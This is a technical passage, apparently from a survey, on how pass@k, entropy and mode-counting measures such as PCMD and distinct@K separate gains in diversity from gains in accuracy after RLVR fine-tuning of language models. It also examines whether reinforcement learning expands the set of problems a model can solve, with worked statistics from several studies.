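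Rath and colleagues found something similar in real training runs. Starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, they trained one version with GRPO and another on its own shortest correct answers. The average number of distinct answers per problem fell by 1.30 with GRPO and rose by 0.56 with the other method, and two entropy measures also moved in opposite directions. Pass@32 was 96.9% with GRPO and 97.2% with the other method. Scores this high leave little room for a difference, but the two models' pass@k also showed no significant difference from k = 4 onward on harder problems, where pass@16 stayed below 67%. Most of the gap in distinct answers arose because the GRPO model was more accurate and gave fewer wrong ones. Among correct solutions, a smaller gap in the variety of wording remained.

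Adding variety on purpose doesn't reliably raise pass@k either. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) describes a way to pick ten varied solutions to a problem. On GSM8K, these solutions were more varied than those from any tested setting of ordinary sampling, but the method did not solve more problems. The ten solutions are not independent, so this is not pass@k in the strict sense. GSM8K is also an easy test, with over 90% of problems solved in ten attempts.

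Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, compared GRPO with and without an entropy bonus. For a 7B model, average pass@32 on six math benchmarks was 77.2% without the bonus and 76.9% with it. For a 1.5B model, it was 70.1% without the bonus and 69.5% with it. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they show no benefit from the bonus. Fu and colleagues argue that because wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones, encouraging variety in general mostly produces more kinds of mistakes.

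### Lower entropy, higher pass@k

A less random model can even have a higher pass@k at large k. If a solution has 50 steps that all have to be right, and the model gets each step right with probability 0.90, p is 0.5% and pass@32 is 15%. If the model becomes less random and that probability rises to 0.95, p is 7.7% and pass@32 is 92%.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, found this kind of pattern in pretraining. They changed the training loss so that some models concentrated more probability on the correct next token and others kept a flatter distribution, and drew 128 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.7. At 4, 10 and 20 billion parameters, the models with more concentrated distributions had higher pass@k curves in mathematics and coding than those with flatter ones.

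The results for their 1B models were mixed. Average pass@64 in mathematics was 31.5% for the low-entropy model, 31.4% for the standard one and 32.0% for the high-entropy one. In coding, the figures were 28.8%, 28.8% and 26.9%, in the same order. All the models used the same temperature, and a lower one might have suited the high-entropy models better. The study is still a clear counterexample to the idea that the model with the higher curve at large k must have more spread-out probabilities. Wu, Wang and colleagues also say that their low-entropy models kept enough variety to cover the solution space. High pass@k scores can't establish that, for the reasons in the table.

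*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023), an older example, introduced a self-training method called ReST-EM. PaLM 2-L generated many solutions to each training problem, and a checker removed the wrong ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on up to ten correct solutions per problem and repeated the process. They measured pass@k to see how this affected diversity. The fine-tuned model did better at every k, and the gap was usually largest at k = 1.

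A general rise in p is enough to explain those curves, though more varied answers may also have contributed. On the MATH benchmark, success rates rose in all four difficulty groups, with the largest rise on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Gains on those problems raise pass@k mainly at small k, so the gain at large k has to come from harder problems, where p also rose.

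### Which curves favor the diversity reading

The diversity reading is most plausible when pass@k rises clearly at large k while pass@1 stays flat or falls slightly. A general improvement in skill would normally raise pass@1 too, while hedging can leave it unchanged or lower it. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* reports theorem-proving results that fit this pattern, and it measures the variety of the proofs separately. But a small improvement on hard problems can produce the same curve, because it adds very little to pass@1.

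Success counts for individual problems can help separate hedging from better skill on hard problems. Hedging should lower p on problems where the starting model's favorite answer was right and raise p on some where that answer was wrong. Better skill should raise p on hard problems without a matching loss elsewhere. An evaluator can sort the problems into easy and hard using half of the starting model's samples, then compare the fine-tuned model with the other half. Using the same samples for both steps would be misleading, because problems with lucky counts would seem to get worse and problems with unlucky counts would seem to get better. A drop on the easy problems is only a hint of hedging, since the model may just be making more mistakes.

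When pass@k rises at every k but most at k = 1, as with ReST-EM, there is little reason to think that diversity increased, because better answers are enough to explain the gains. An unchanged pass@k at large k is weak evidence of whether diversity changed, especially when scores are near 95%, as in *Beyond Correctness*.

When pass@1 rises and pass@k falls at large k, it is reasonable to suspect a loss of variety. *INFUSER* (2026), which describes another self-training method, reports that the trained model's curve crossed the starting model's at k = 4 on a general reasoning benchmark, and attributes this to "more consistent but less diverse outputs". The crossing shows that p fell on some problems, but the model could have replaced the lost correct answers with one repeated mistake or many different ones.

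## Measuring diversity directly beside pass@k

An evaluator can also use the answers sampled for pass@k to measure how much a model's answers vary. This requires a rule for when two answers count as different and a formula that turns the resulting groups into a number. Some disagreements about whether fine-tuning reduces diversity come from using different rules or formulas.

### What counts as a different answer

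Take the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. One solution uses the quadratic formula and writes out every step, and another uses the same formula but simplifies at once. A third factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, use this example to show that a text-based measure can count the first two as diverse even though only the third uses another method. All three have the same final answer. An evaluator can compare answers by:

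- **Wording.** A program can compare texts cheaply, but it also counts rephrasing as variety.
- **Final answer.** The checker usually extracts this already. If a problem has only one right answer, though, this rule can't distinguish between correct solutions.
- **Method.** Someone has to judge which solutions share an approach. Hu and colleagues give a larger language model all the solutions to a problem and ask it to group them by their main idea. The result is only as good as that model's grouping.
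- **Solution mode returned by the checker.** Some tasks have several right answers that a program can tell apart. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of such tasks, called ModeBench. In one of them, the model picks ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits, and two answers are the same mode if they use the same ingredients.

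### Entropy and distinct word sequences

Token entropy measures how spread out a model's next-token probabilities are. At each position in the text, it equals −Σ p log p, summed over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 if one token is certain and 0.69 if two tokens each have probability 1/2. The evaluator averages it over all positions. The average includes both right and wrong answers, and it depends on wording as well as method. Lochab and colleagues found that training methods designed to keep entropy high did not reliably increase the variety of equations in correct solutions, and sometimes reduced it.

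Answer entropy applies the same formula to final answers. If half of a model's samples end in 12 and half in 15, the answer entropy is 0.69. Rath and colleagues treat unreadable answers as a separate category, so a model that often fails to give an answer doesn't look more consistent than it is. Like a count of different answers, answer entropy tends to fall as accuracy rises.

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-word sequences, including repeats. Restricting it to correct answers keeps new kinds of mistakes from raising the score. The score still measures wording, and it falls as the amount of text grows, because longer texts repeat more phrases.

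### Counting the correct modes

Let p be the success probability on a problem and q the share of correct answers that belong to a given mode. One sample then hits that mode with probability pq. The expected number of different correct modes in K samples is

distinct@K = Σ [1 − (1 − pq)^K], summed over the modes.

Distinct@K is the pass@k formula applied to each mode separately and added up. The unbiased estimator also applies to each mode, with c replaced by the number of correct answers in that mode. Suppose six of ten answers are correct, four in one mode and two in another. The estimated chance that five answers include the larger mode is 0.976, and the chance that they include the smaller one is 0.778, so distinct@5 is 1.75. If all correct answers belong to one mode, distinct@K equals pass@K.

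Other papers use the same formula under different names. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) calls it U@k and applies it to database queries, grouped by structure. *QUATRO* (Lee, Lyou and colleagues, 2026) calls it UCC@k, for unique correct count, and applies it to mathematical solutions, grouped by text similarity. Scores from the two papers are not comparable, because a change of wording can create a new group when answers are grouped by text similarity but not when they are grouped by structure.

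### Separating variety from accuracy

Distinct@K rises when a model becomes more accurate, even if its correct answers are spread over the modes exactly as before. To remove this effect, d'Aliberti and colleagues use pairwise correct-mode diversity:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q².

PCMD is the probability that two randomly chosen correct answers to a problem belong to different modes. It is 0 if all correct answers share one mode and 1 − 1/m if they are spread evenly over m modes. The value 1/(1 − PCMD) is the effective number of modes, which is 2 for an even split between two modes.

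| Success probability p | Mode shares | pass@8 | distinct@8 | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | one mode | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 95% and 5% | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 50% and 50% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The first two models have the same pass@8 but differ on both of the other measures. But if fine-tuning turned the model in the last row into the one in the third, Distinct@8 would almost double, from 0.67 to 1.28, even though the model would give nearly all its correct answers in one mode. PCMD would fall from 0.50 to 0.10.

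The estimate of PCMD is the fraction of pairs of correct answers that belong to different modes. With four correct answers in one mode and two in another, 8 of the 15 pairs differ, which gives 0.53. Putting the observed shares into the formula gives 0.44, because that calculation also pairs each answer with itself.

PCMD is insensitive to rare modes. A mode with a 1% share adds only 0.02 to it, but at p = 0.8 the same mode adds 0.87 to distinct@256. PCMD also needs at least two correct answers per problem. If p is 1%, 32 samples have only a 4% chance of containing at least two correct ones, so most such problems drop out of the average. If fine-tuning raises p to 3%, the chance becomes 25%, and the tuned model's average then includes hard problems that the starting model's average leaves out. Unless they say otherwise, d'Aliberti and colleagues average each model over its own eligible problems,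 and they acknowledge that differences can partly reflect which problems qualify. Restricting both averages to problems that qualify for both models avoids this but leaves out most of the hard ones.

Another way to remove the effect of accuracy is to compare the expected number of modes among a fixed number of correct answers. For two correct answers, this number is exactly 1 + PCMD. For ten, it includes more of the rare modes, but fewer problems have enough correct answers to estimate it.

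### Two ways of training, one pass@32

Rath and colleagues took several of these measurements when they compared GRPO with training a model on its own shortest correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 1,500 grade-school problems and tested it on 100 others. The table shows how diversity changed between the first and last evaluations during training.

| Measure | GRPO | Own shortest correct answers |
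|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 63.4% | 57.1% |
| pass@8 | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| pass@32 | 96.9% | 97.2% |
| Change in token entropy | −0.055 | +0.028 |
| Change in answer entropy | −0.164 | +0.091 |
| Change in distinct answers per problem | −1.30 | +0.56 |
| Distinct-3 among correct solutions | 0.436 | 0.512 |

Entropy and the number of distinct answers changed in opposite directions in all three training runs, but much of the difference comes from GRPO's higher accuracy. When Rath and colleagues compared exactly four wrong answers per problem, the share that were distinct was 0.873 for GRPO and 0.898 for the other method, a gap of less than 3%.

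The 15% gap in distinct-3 among correct solutions is better evidence. GRPO's solutions were longer, which lowers distinct-3, but cutting all solutions to the same number of words left a gap of 14%. This cut doesn't control for the number of solutions. The GRPO model gave about 11% more correct ones, and pooling more solutions also lowers the score. But even if the extra solutions had contained no new word sequences, the score would have dropped by only about 10%, so they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Distinct-3 measures only wording, though, and nobody checked whether the GRPO model used fewer methods.

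On 100 harder problems from MATH-500, GRPO beat training on the shortest correct answers at k = 1 and k = 2, but the starting model scored higher than both at every k. Training on the shortest correct answers lowered the score by 3 to 3.5 points at k = 1, 2 and 4. The GRPO model was 0.7 points behind the starting model at k = 1 and 3.7 behind at k = 16, though neither difference was statistically significant. GRPO therefore led the other method because its score fell less, not because it improved on the starting model. On the easier MATH-500 problems, GRPO improved on the starting model by about 3 points at k = 1.

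These results all come from one small model. The distinct-3 results rest on two training runs instead of three because a logging error overwrote some of the data. The study could also have missed small differences at the larger k. The two training methods differ in several ways, so the results don't show which feature of GRPO reduced variety.

Rath and colleagues point out that other researchers found that GRPO raised token entropy in 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. A training method's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another, which is a good reason to measure diversity in each case.

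### Similar scores at k = 128 and k = 256

A larger k doesn't remove the problem. Lee and colleagues compared ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. GRPO and a related method called GPG had almost the same average pass@256 on six benchmarks, 64.4% and 64.3%, but average UCC@256 was about 14 for GRPO and 42 for GPG.

These counts can't be the number of different ways a problem was solved. Lee and colleagues' own training method reached 97 "unique" correct solutions per problem on MATH500, and few school competition problems can be solved in 97 ways. Their grouping compares the words two solutions use, giving more weight to rare words, so it counts solutions as different even when they differ mainly in presentation. The result is good evidence that the GPG model repeats itself less than the GRPO model, but weak evidence that it can solve problems in more ways.

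Moussa and colleagues used a stricter rule. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to turn questions into database queries and grouped correct queries by structure, for example by whether a query joins two tables or uses a nested query to filter one. Their method, EliteReplay, first uses the starting model to search for varied correct queries, then keeps training on them during GRPO. They compared it with MaxRL, a form of RLVR that gives more weight to hard problems. On the BIRD benchmark, pass@128 was 74.8% for EliteReplay and 73.7% for MaxRL, but U@128 was 9.1 for EliteReplay and 6.2 for MaxRL.

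The starting model's pass@128 was 73.6%, almost the same as MaxRL's, but these similar scores don't show that MaxRL preserved the starting model's variety. Moussa and colleagues checked which of the starting model's correct query structures each trained model still produced. EliteReplay reproduced 62% of them, while MaxRL and three other methods reproduced between 34% and 39%. Even an unchanged model would not reach 100% on this test, because a structure that appears in one of 128 samples has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next 128, but the gap between the methods is still too large to dismiss.

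Different query structures may be of little use to someone who only wants the right rows from a database, but they matter more when a question is ambiguous. For example, "employees of a department" could mean current employees or everyone who ever worked there. On a benchmark of such questions, EliteReplay produced correct queries for both readings within 128 samples on 27.0% of questions, compared with at most 14.2% for the other trained models. The starting model did so on 37.0%, so even the best training method reduced this ability.

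### Results from ModeBench

ModeBench has five kinds of task: coloring a graph, reaching a target number with given numbers, writing a short Python function that finds factors, choosing steps to solve an equation, and planning a snack. The checker returns each correct answer's mode, so no model has to judge how similar answers are.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on each kind of task with GRPO, a variant of it called Dr. GRPO, and MaxRL, using five training runs per combination. PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the starting model found more than one mode for 73 of 128 test problems. After training with Dr. GRPO, the number was as low as 22.

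Pass@k can rise even when PCMD ends up near zero, as it did in one training run with a 7-billion-parameter model. On the target-number task, MaxRL raised pass@8 from 47% to 63%, but after training, two correct answers to the same problem belonged to different modes only 0.1% of the time. The rise in pass@8 was a real gain in accuracy but not evidence of more varied solutions.

Much stronger models also concentrate on few modes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, solved between 97.5% and 99.4% of problems within eight answers on four of the tasks, depending on difficulty, but those eight answers contained an average of only 1.5 to 1.9 correct modes. On 128 of the harder graph problems, all 1,024 of its answers were correct, but 95% of pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. An even spread over the known solutions would have given about 19%. On a subset of these problems,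 512 answers per problem contained only 1.7 different colorings on average. A model can therefore have a nearly perfect pass@8 with very little variety. These results don't show that fine-tuning caused the concentration, because there was no earlier version of the model to compare.

Measured diversity depends on the prompt and on how a mode is defined. Removing the guidance on the order of operations from the equation task's prompt led GPT-5.6 Sol to produce nearly one more mode per eight correct answers at the two harder levels. On the Python task, a mode is the list of factors that the function returns, and a problem has hundreds of valid lists. A model that always returns the smallest factor makes a sensible choice but gets a PCMD of zero. d'Aliberti and colleagues also tried a broader definition that treats the two factors in a pair as equivalent. On one set of problems, this cut the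 advantage of their training method from 0.43 extra modes in eight answers to 0.08.

That method stores one example of each correct mode the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. It raised both accuracy and PCMD on average. To see whether the extra modes were useful, the researchers removed one option from each problem, such as a color or an ingredient, and checked whether any of four earlier correct answers still worked. Compared with ordinary Dr. GRPO, the method raised the chance that at least one still worked by about 20 percentage points on the graph task but made almost no difference on the equation task.

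Direct measurement sometimes supports reading a pass@k gain as a gain in diversity. d'Aliberti and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning turned off at temperatures from 0 to 2. As temperature rose, single-answer accuracy fell from 62.1% to 55.9%, while pass@8 rose from 65.6% to 79.4% and distinct@8 from 0.67 to 1.15. Subtracting pass@8 from distinct@8 gives the average number of correct modes beyond the first, which rose from 0.02 to 0.35. The gain in pass@8 came with more varied correct answers and required no training.

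### Where the alternatives go

A model can stop producing a solution because it no longer starts on that solution or because it can no longer finish it. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, distinguished these causes using the target-number task, for which a program can list every solution. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning, drew 320 answers to each of 150 test problems at several points in training, and measured the share of all valid solutions that the model found.

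This share fell from 33.7% at step 50 to 11.1% at step 275, a drop of 67%, while pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. The starting model had found only 9.7% of the solutions, because fewer than 3% of its answers were in a readable format. Training therefore first raised the share and then removed most of that gain. On 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share fell from 56.4% to 28.6%, so the later loss did not come only from failing on more problems.

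Most of the change was at the beginning of the answer. Zhou and Li took valid solutions and measured how much the log probability of each token fell between steps 25 and 275. The average drop was 4.50 per token before the first arithmetic operation and 0.28 after it. They then gave the trained model an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *". It completed a solution from a chosen group 21.2% of the time with an opening and 1.8% of the time without one. The step-50 model, given the same kind of opening, did so 11.3% of the time. The trained model had become better at finishing these solutions, but it seldom started them on its own.

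This task makes the result more likely, because only about six to ten tokens remain after the first operation. Longer mathematics problems leave more room for later mistakes. Still, when Zhou and Li gave trained models first calculations that only the starting model had used, the trained models reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500.

They also found a case where diversity fell sharply while pass@k stayed nearly flat. RLVR moved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks only from 75.4% to 76.0%, but the share of distinct calculation sequences among its answers fell from 78.0% to 44.4%. Some of that drop may reflect fewer mistakes, since the share includes wrong answers and pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 51.0%.

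Training doesn't always have this effect. OLMo-3, another 7-billion-parameter model, went through supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred answers and then RLVR. From the first stage to the last, its pass@1 rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, while its share of distinct calculation sequences barely changed, from 77.0% to 76.3%. A model's variety also depends heavily on the examples it learns from. In a separate experiment with supervised fine-tuning on the target-number task, the model found 47.1% of the valid solutions to new problems when it was shown one solution per training problem, and 76.6% when it was shown eight.

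### Counting only outputs that are good enough

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) appeared to reach the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They found that preference-tuned models, which learn from judgments of which answers are better, were more diverse than models with only supervised fine-tuning.

They used 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified a function's input but not what it should compute, and drew 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on all inputs. They also tested 100 creative-writing prompts, with a language model judging quality and similarity. Preference-tuned models scored about 0.8 standard deviations higher in programming and 1.5 higher in writing.

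Their measure combines validity and variety. If two outputs count as diverse only when both are valid and they differ, the score is p² × PCMD, where p is now the probability of a valid output. A model with p = 0.4 and ten equally common valid programs scores 0.14, while one with p = 0.9 and only two equally common valid programs scores 0.41. The second model is more useful to someone who wants a few working programs from a small number of samples, though its valid programs are much less varied. Shypula and colleagues found the same pattern among valid programs, where the preference-tuned models produced more repeats than the supervised ones.

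So their results are compatible with the loss of variety on ModeBench. The formula they print for programs also counts a pair as different when only one of the programs is valid. Taken literally, it would give 0.5 to a model that writes the same valid program half of the time and fails otherwise. The formula for creative writing doesn't have this problem, and the results for creative writing agree with those for programs.

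The share of a diversity loss that comes from removing bad answers seems to depend on the task. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of Olmo 3 through their training stages and split the loss into removed errors and greater similarity among correct outputs. Removed errors accounted for nearly all of the loss on some tasks, but on others most of it came from correct outputs becoming more alike. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from only two teacher models caused a steep early loss, while with broader data the sharpest drop came later, during preference training.

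### Testing a diversity claim about pass@32

Suppose pass@1 is flat after fine-tuning but pass@32 has risen. A higher PCMD would show that the model's correct answers had become more varied, but mostly on problems it solves often. The rise in pass@32 comes from problems with a low p, which seldom have two correct answers to compare. Measuring variety on these problems takes more samples. At p = 2%, 500 samples contain about ten correct answers, enough for a rough count of modes.

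Even then, the modes of correct answers may be the wrong thing to measure. A model can raise pass@32 by spreading its attempts over several candidate answers, most of them wrong, and PCMD excludes wrong answers. In the following example, there is one right answer, and p rises from 1% to 3% in both cases.

| Model | Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Other wrong answers | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
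| Starting model | 1% | 99% | 0% | 28% |
| Tuned, more varied | 3% | 60% | 37% | 62% |
| Tuned, hardly more varied | 3% | 97% | 0% | 62% |

Only the middle row supports the claim that the model's likely answers have become more diverse. The share of samples that give the most common final answer distinguishes the two tuned models, and an evaluator can compute it from the samples already drawn for pass@32.

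## Judging whether fine-tuning made new problems solvable

Researchers often treat pass@256 as the share of problems a model can solve at all, and call the limit of what it can solve its reasoning boundary. If that is right, a fine-tuned model with a higher pass@256 than its starting model would have learned to solve new problems. If pass@256 stayed flat while pass@1 rose, training would only have made existing solutions more frequent, and the starting model would limit what further training of the same kind could achieve.

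### Solvable within how many attempts

Nearly any model would solve nearly any problem with unlimited attempts, so "solvable" is a useful label only for a stated number of attempts. Even then, the boundary isn't sharp. With 256 attempts, a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem at least once if its success rate per attempt is 0.04%, and a 90% chance if the rate is 0.9%. Between those rates, luck largely decides whether the problem counts as solvable. With 1,024 attempts, the corresponding rates are 0.01% and 0.22%, so more problems can count as solvable without any change to the model.

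Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, define the capability boundary as the set of problems for which pass@k is above zero with unlimited attempts. In practice, they count the problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

The boundary also depends on what a model may do in one attempt. Zhai and colleagues studied agents that can search a small collection of paragraphs before answering, and introduced PASS@(k,T), which is pass@k with at most T rounds of searching per attempt. On 100 questions that need two linked searches, their starting model solved 3 within 64 attempts when it could not search, 67 with one search and 77 with up to five. Temperature, truncation and the length limit can also change the boundary.

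Two models can also use different amounts of compute at the same k. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, the trained model's answers were about twice as long as the starting model's, so the starting model could make about 512 attempts with the compute the trained model used for 256. Comparing them at the same k therefore favors the trained model if the goal is to measure what each can solve with a fixed amount of compute.

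### Starting models that catch up

Much of the current debate responds to an April 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which compared starting models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, a math-specialized Qwen model and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks. They drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem.

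The trained models led at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128, or roughly 24 of the benchmark's 272 problems. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong results on AIME 2024, led by up to nearly 30 points at k = 1 and also lost their lead as k grew. The pattern was the same on the programming and image tests.

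A more controlled experiment gave a less dramatic result. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, using six reinforcement learning algorithms that differ mainly in how they turn rewards into updates. They then tested each version on 821 Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500.

| Model | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
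| Starting model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% | 97.2% |
| ReMax | 23.8% | 67.5% | 96.6% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0% | 69.7% | 96.8% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% | 96.4% |

Three of the six algorithms beat the starting model at k = 256 on the Omni-MATH problems, but only by one to five problems out of 821. All six beat it on MATH500, also by small margins. These results are good evidence that pass@1 can more than double with little change in the number of problems solved within 256 attempts, but weak evidence that RLVR always shrinks that number.

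The evidence for shrinkage is stronger after longer training. After 450 steps of GRPO, pass@1 on the 2,000 training problems had risen from 9.9% to 42.5%, but pass@256 had fallen from 67.2% to 64.3%, even though the model had repeatedly received rewards on these problems.

### Whether the solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues also argue that the starting model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. Their evidence is perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model. It is computed by averaging the negative log probability of each token given the preceding text, then exponentiating the result. A perplexity of 2 is equivalent, on average, to choosing between two equally likely tokens at each step.

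They picked two AIME 2024 problems at random, drew 16 answers to each from the starting model and 16 from the trained one, and computed the starting model's perplexity on both sets. The perplexities of the trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the starting model's own answers, so the starting model tends to write answers like these.

Two problems are a small sample, and averaging over tokens can hide the one step that matters. If a 1,000-token solution contains a single token to which the starting model gives a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The starting model would give high probability to almost all of the solution but would still hardly ever write it. Low perplexity therefore shows that the trained model's writing resembles the starting model's, but it can't show that the starting model was likely to produce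 every necessary step.

Yue and colleagues also tested a distilled model, which is trained to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, is Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k was well above the starting model's at every k measured, and Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add reasoning patterns that RLVR does not.

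This is plausible because a teacher can supply solutions that the student would almost never sample. But the released models in the comparison were trained by different teams on different data, so they differed in more than the type of training.

### Gains hidden inside a net loss

A change in pass@256 is the net result of problems gained and problems lost. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026) uses this to argue that a model may have gained new abilities even if its curve falls.

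As described earlier, one success in eight sampled answers already puts a problem's estimated pass@256 near 1. The argument is that most training updates can therefore barely raise it, but they still change weights the model uses for other problems, and some rare solutions to those problems may disappear. Pass@256 could then fall even while the model learns to solve some new problems.

To look for such gains, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems and tested it on 976 other problems from three benchmarks, drawing 256 answers per problem at each of six checkpoints. The starting model had solved 711 of the 976 problems and failed on 265. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By the end of training, it solved only 38 of them and failed on 152 of the 711 that the starting model had solved, a net loss of 114 problems.

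Some of these changes are luck, and the researchers worked out how much luck could explain. Suppose a problem has no correct answers in the first 256 samples and c in the second. If p did not change, each correct answer was about equally likely to turn up in either batch, so the chance that all c fall in the second is

C(256, c) / C(512, c),

which is 50% for c = 1 and 3% for c = 5. Of the 38 problems gained by the end, 21 had only one correct answer and just 3 had five or more. The losses are firmer. The starting model had solved 91 of the 152 lost problems at least twice and 32 of them at least five times.

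Two batches drawn from an unchanged model would show about as many gains as losses. The large excess of losses must therefore be mostly real, but the 38 gains could be largely noise. The results across all six checkpoints give somewhat better evidence of real gains, since 68 of the 265 problems were solved at two or more checkpoints in a row, and eleven had at least five correct answers at some checkpoint. However, six chances per problem also leave more room for luck. The tracking shows that a net loss can contain gains, and suggests that a modest number of these were real.

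In another experiment, the overtraining study restricted training to problems with no correct answer among the eight samples. Every sampled answer to such a problem is wrong, so the updates can only make those wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the two harder benchmarks. Training only on problems with more correct samples lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the number of correct samples.

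This supports the idea that updates on already solved problems cause much of the drop in pass@256. Fewer updates might explain a smaller drop, but not a rise above the starting model. The rise doesn't show that the model learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, because a group of eight failures is common on solvable problems too. A model with a pass@256 of 99% on a problem fails all eight attempts 87% of the time. The restricted training may have raised pass@256 by making rare solutions more common. The results also come from single training runs with one 7-billion-parameter model.

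### How training can lose a rare solution

Zhou (July 2026) suggests that the losses on rarely solved problems described earlier occur because training may never sample the rare solutions. If p = 0.01, the chance that a group of eight answers contains no correct one is 0.99^8, or 92%. The chance is 98% at p = 0.002 and 66% at p = 0.05.

GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers, because their rewards are all equal. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the weights, which in Zhou's account can make a rare correct solution even less likely before training samples and rewards it. If training could average over every possible answer, the reward would raise the probability p of a correct answer whenever p was above zero, so the drop comes from sampling too few answers.

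The 92% applies to one group of eight answers, but training usually returns to a problem many times. Over 20 epochs, the model would produce 160 answers per problem. If p stayed at 0.01, all 160 would be wrong on only about 20% of such problems. If p stayed at 0.002, all would be wrong on about 73%. The explanation is therefore most plausible when p is well below 0.01 or drops early in training.

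If this is right, drawing more answers should help. Yue and colleagues raised the number of answers per training problem from 8 to 32, which reduces the chance of missing a solution with p = 0.01 from 92% to 72%. Pass@128 improved, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. They stopped this run after 220 steps because it used so much compute, and the shorter training may itself have preserved some rare solutions.

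Zhou tested the explanation by sorting problems by the starting model's success rate, using separate samples for sorting and evaluation. On problems with a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%, ordinary GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points. The variant mentioned earlier, which keeps the model close to its original behavior on training problems where all eight samples failed, raised it by about 2 points.

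These measurements warrant caution. The counts of lost problems are inconsistent, as noted earlier. The pass@1 and pass@256 values for the starting model and one of the three GRPO runs also match those that Yue and colleagues had already published, to the last decimal on both benchmarks. Zhou describes the values as direct measurements, but separate training and sampling would be unlikely to reproduce so many figures exactly. The calculation about groups of eight does not depend on these measurements.

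The two explanations lead to opposite remedies. Zhou stops reward training on problems with no success in eight samples, while the overtraining study trains on those problems and cuts back on the rest. Both report a higher pass@256 than with ordinary RLVR. They agree that training on problems the model already solves can harm its performance on others, but neither compares its remedy with the other's, so it is unclear whether reward training should include the unsolved problems.

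### Agents that search

Some fine-tuned models have a higher pass@k than their starting model at large k. The agents trained by Zhai and colleagues are an example, and their curves have the shape that people often read as a gain in diversity. Zhai and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained one version with GRPO on 200 questions and another with SFT on example searches and answers for the same questions. The table gives pass@k on the 100 questions that need two linked searches, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality, with up to five searches per attempt.

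| Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77.0% |
| GRPO | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| SFT | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73.0% |

Zhai and colleagues make a stronger claim than the data support when they conclude that reinforcement learning gave the agent abilities that the starting model lacked at any number of attempts. The GRPO agent solved five questions that the starting model did not, and failed on one that the starting model solved. If a change in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one among six questions would happen 22% of the time. Between training steps 850 and 1,000, the GRPO agent's pass@64 rose from 78% to 81%, nearly as much as its final lead over the starting model.

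On 100 mathematics problems that were not part of the training, the GRPO agent gained three and lost three. This roughly indicates how many problems can switch between solved and unsolved without any useful training. The evidence gets a little better with the addition of 100 questions that compare two things and need two separate searches, where the split was again five to one.

A larger k could reverse the order of the two models. Between k = 16 and k = 64, the starting model's score rose by 9.5 points and the GRPO agent's by 12, so neither curve had leveled off. A question that the starting model failed 64 times may still have a chance of success per attempt, p, as high as 4.6%, and at that rate 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it. Zhai and colleagues sampled only at a temperature of 0.7, and a different temperature might have raised the starting model's curve.

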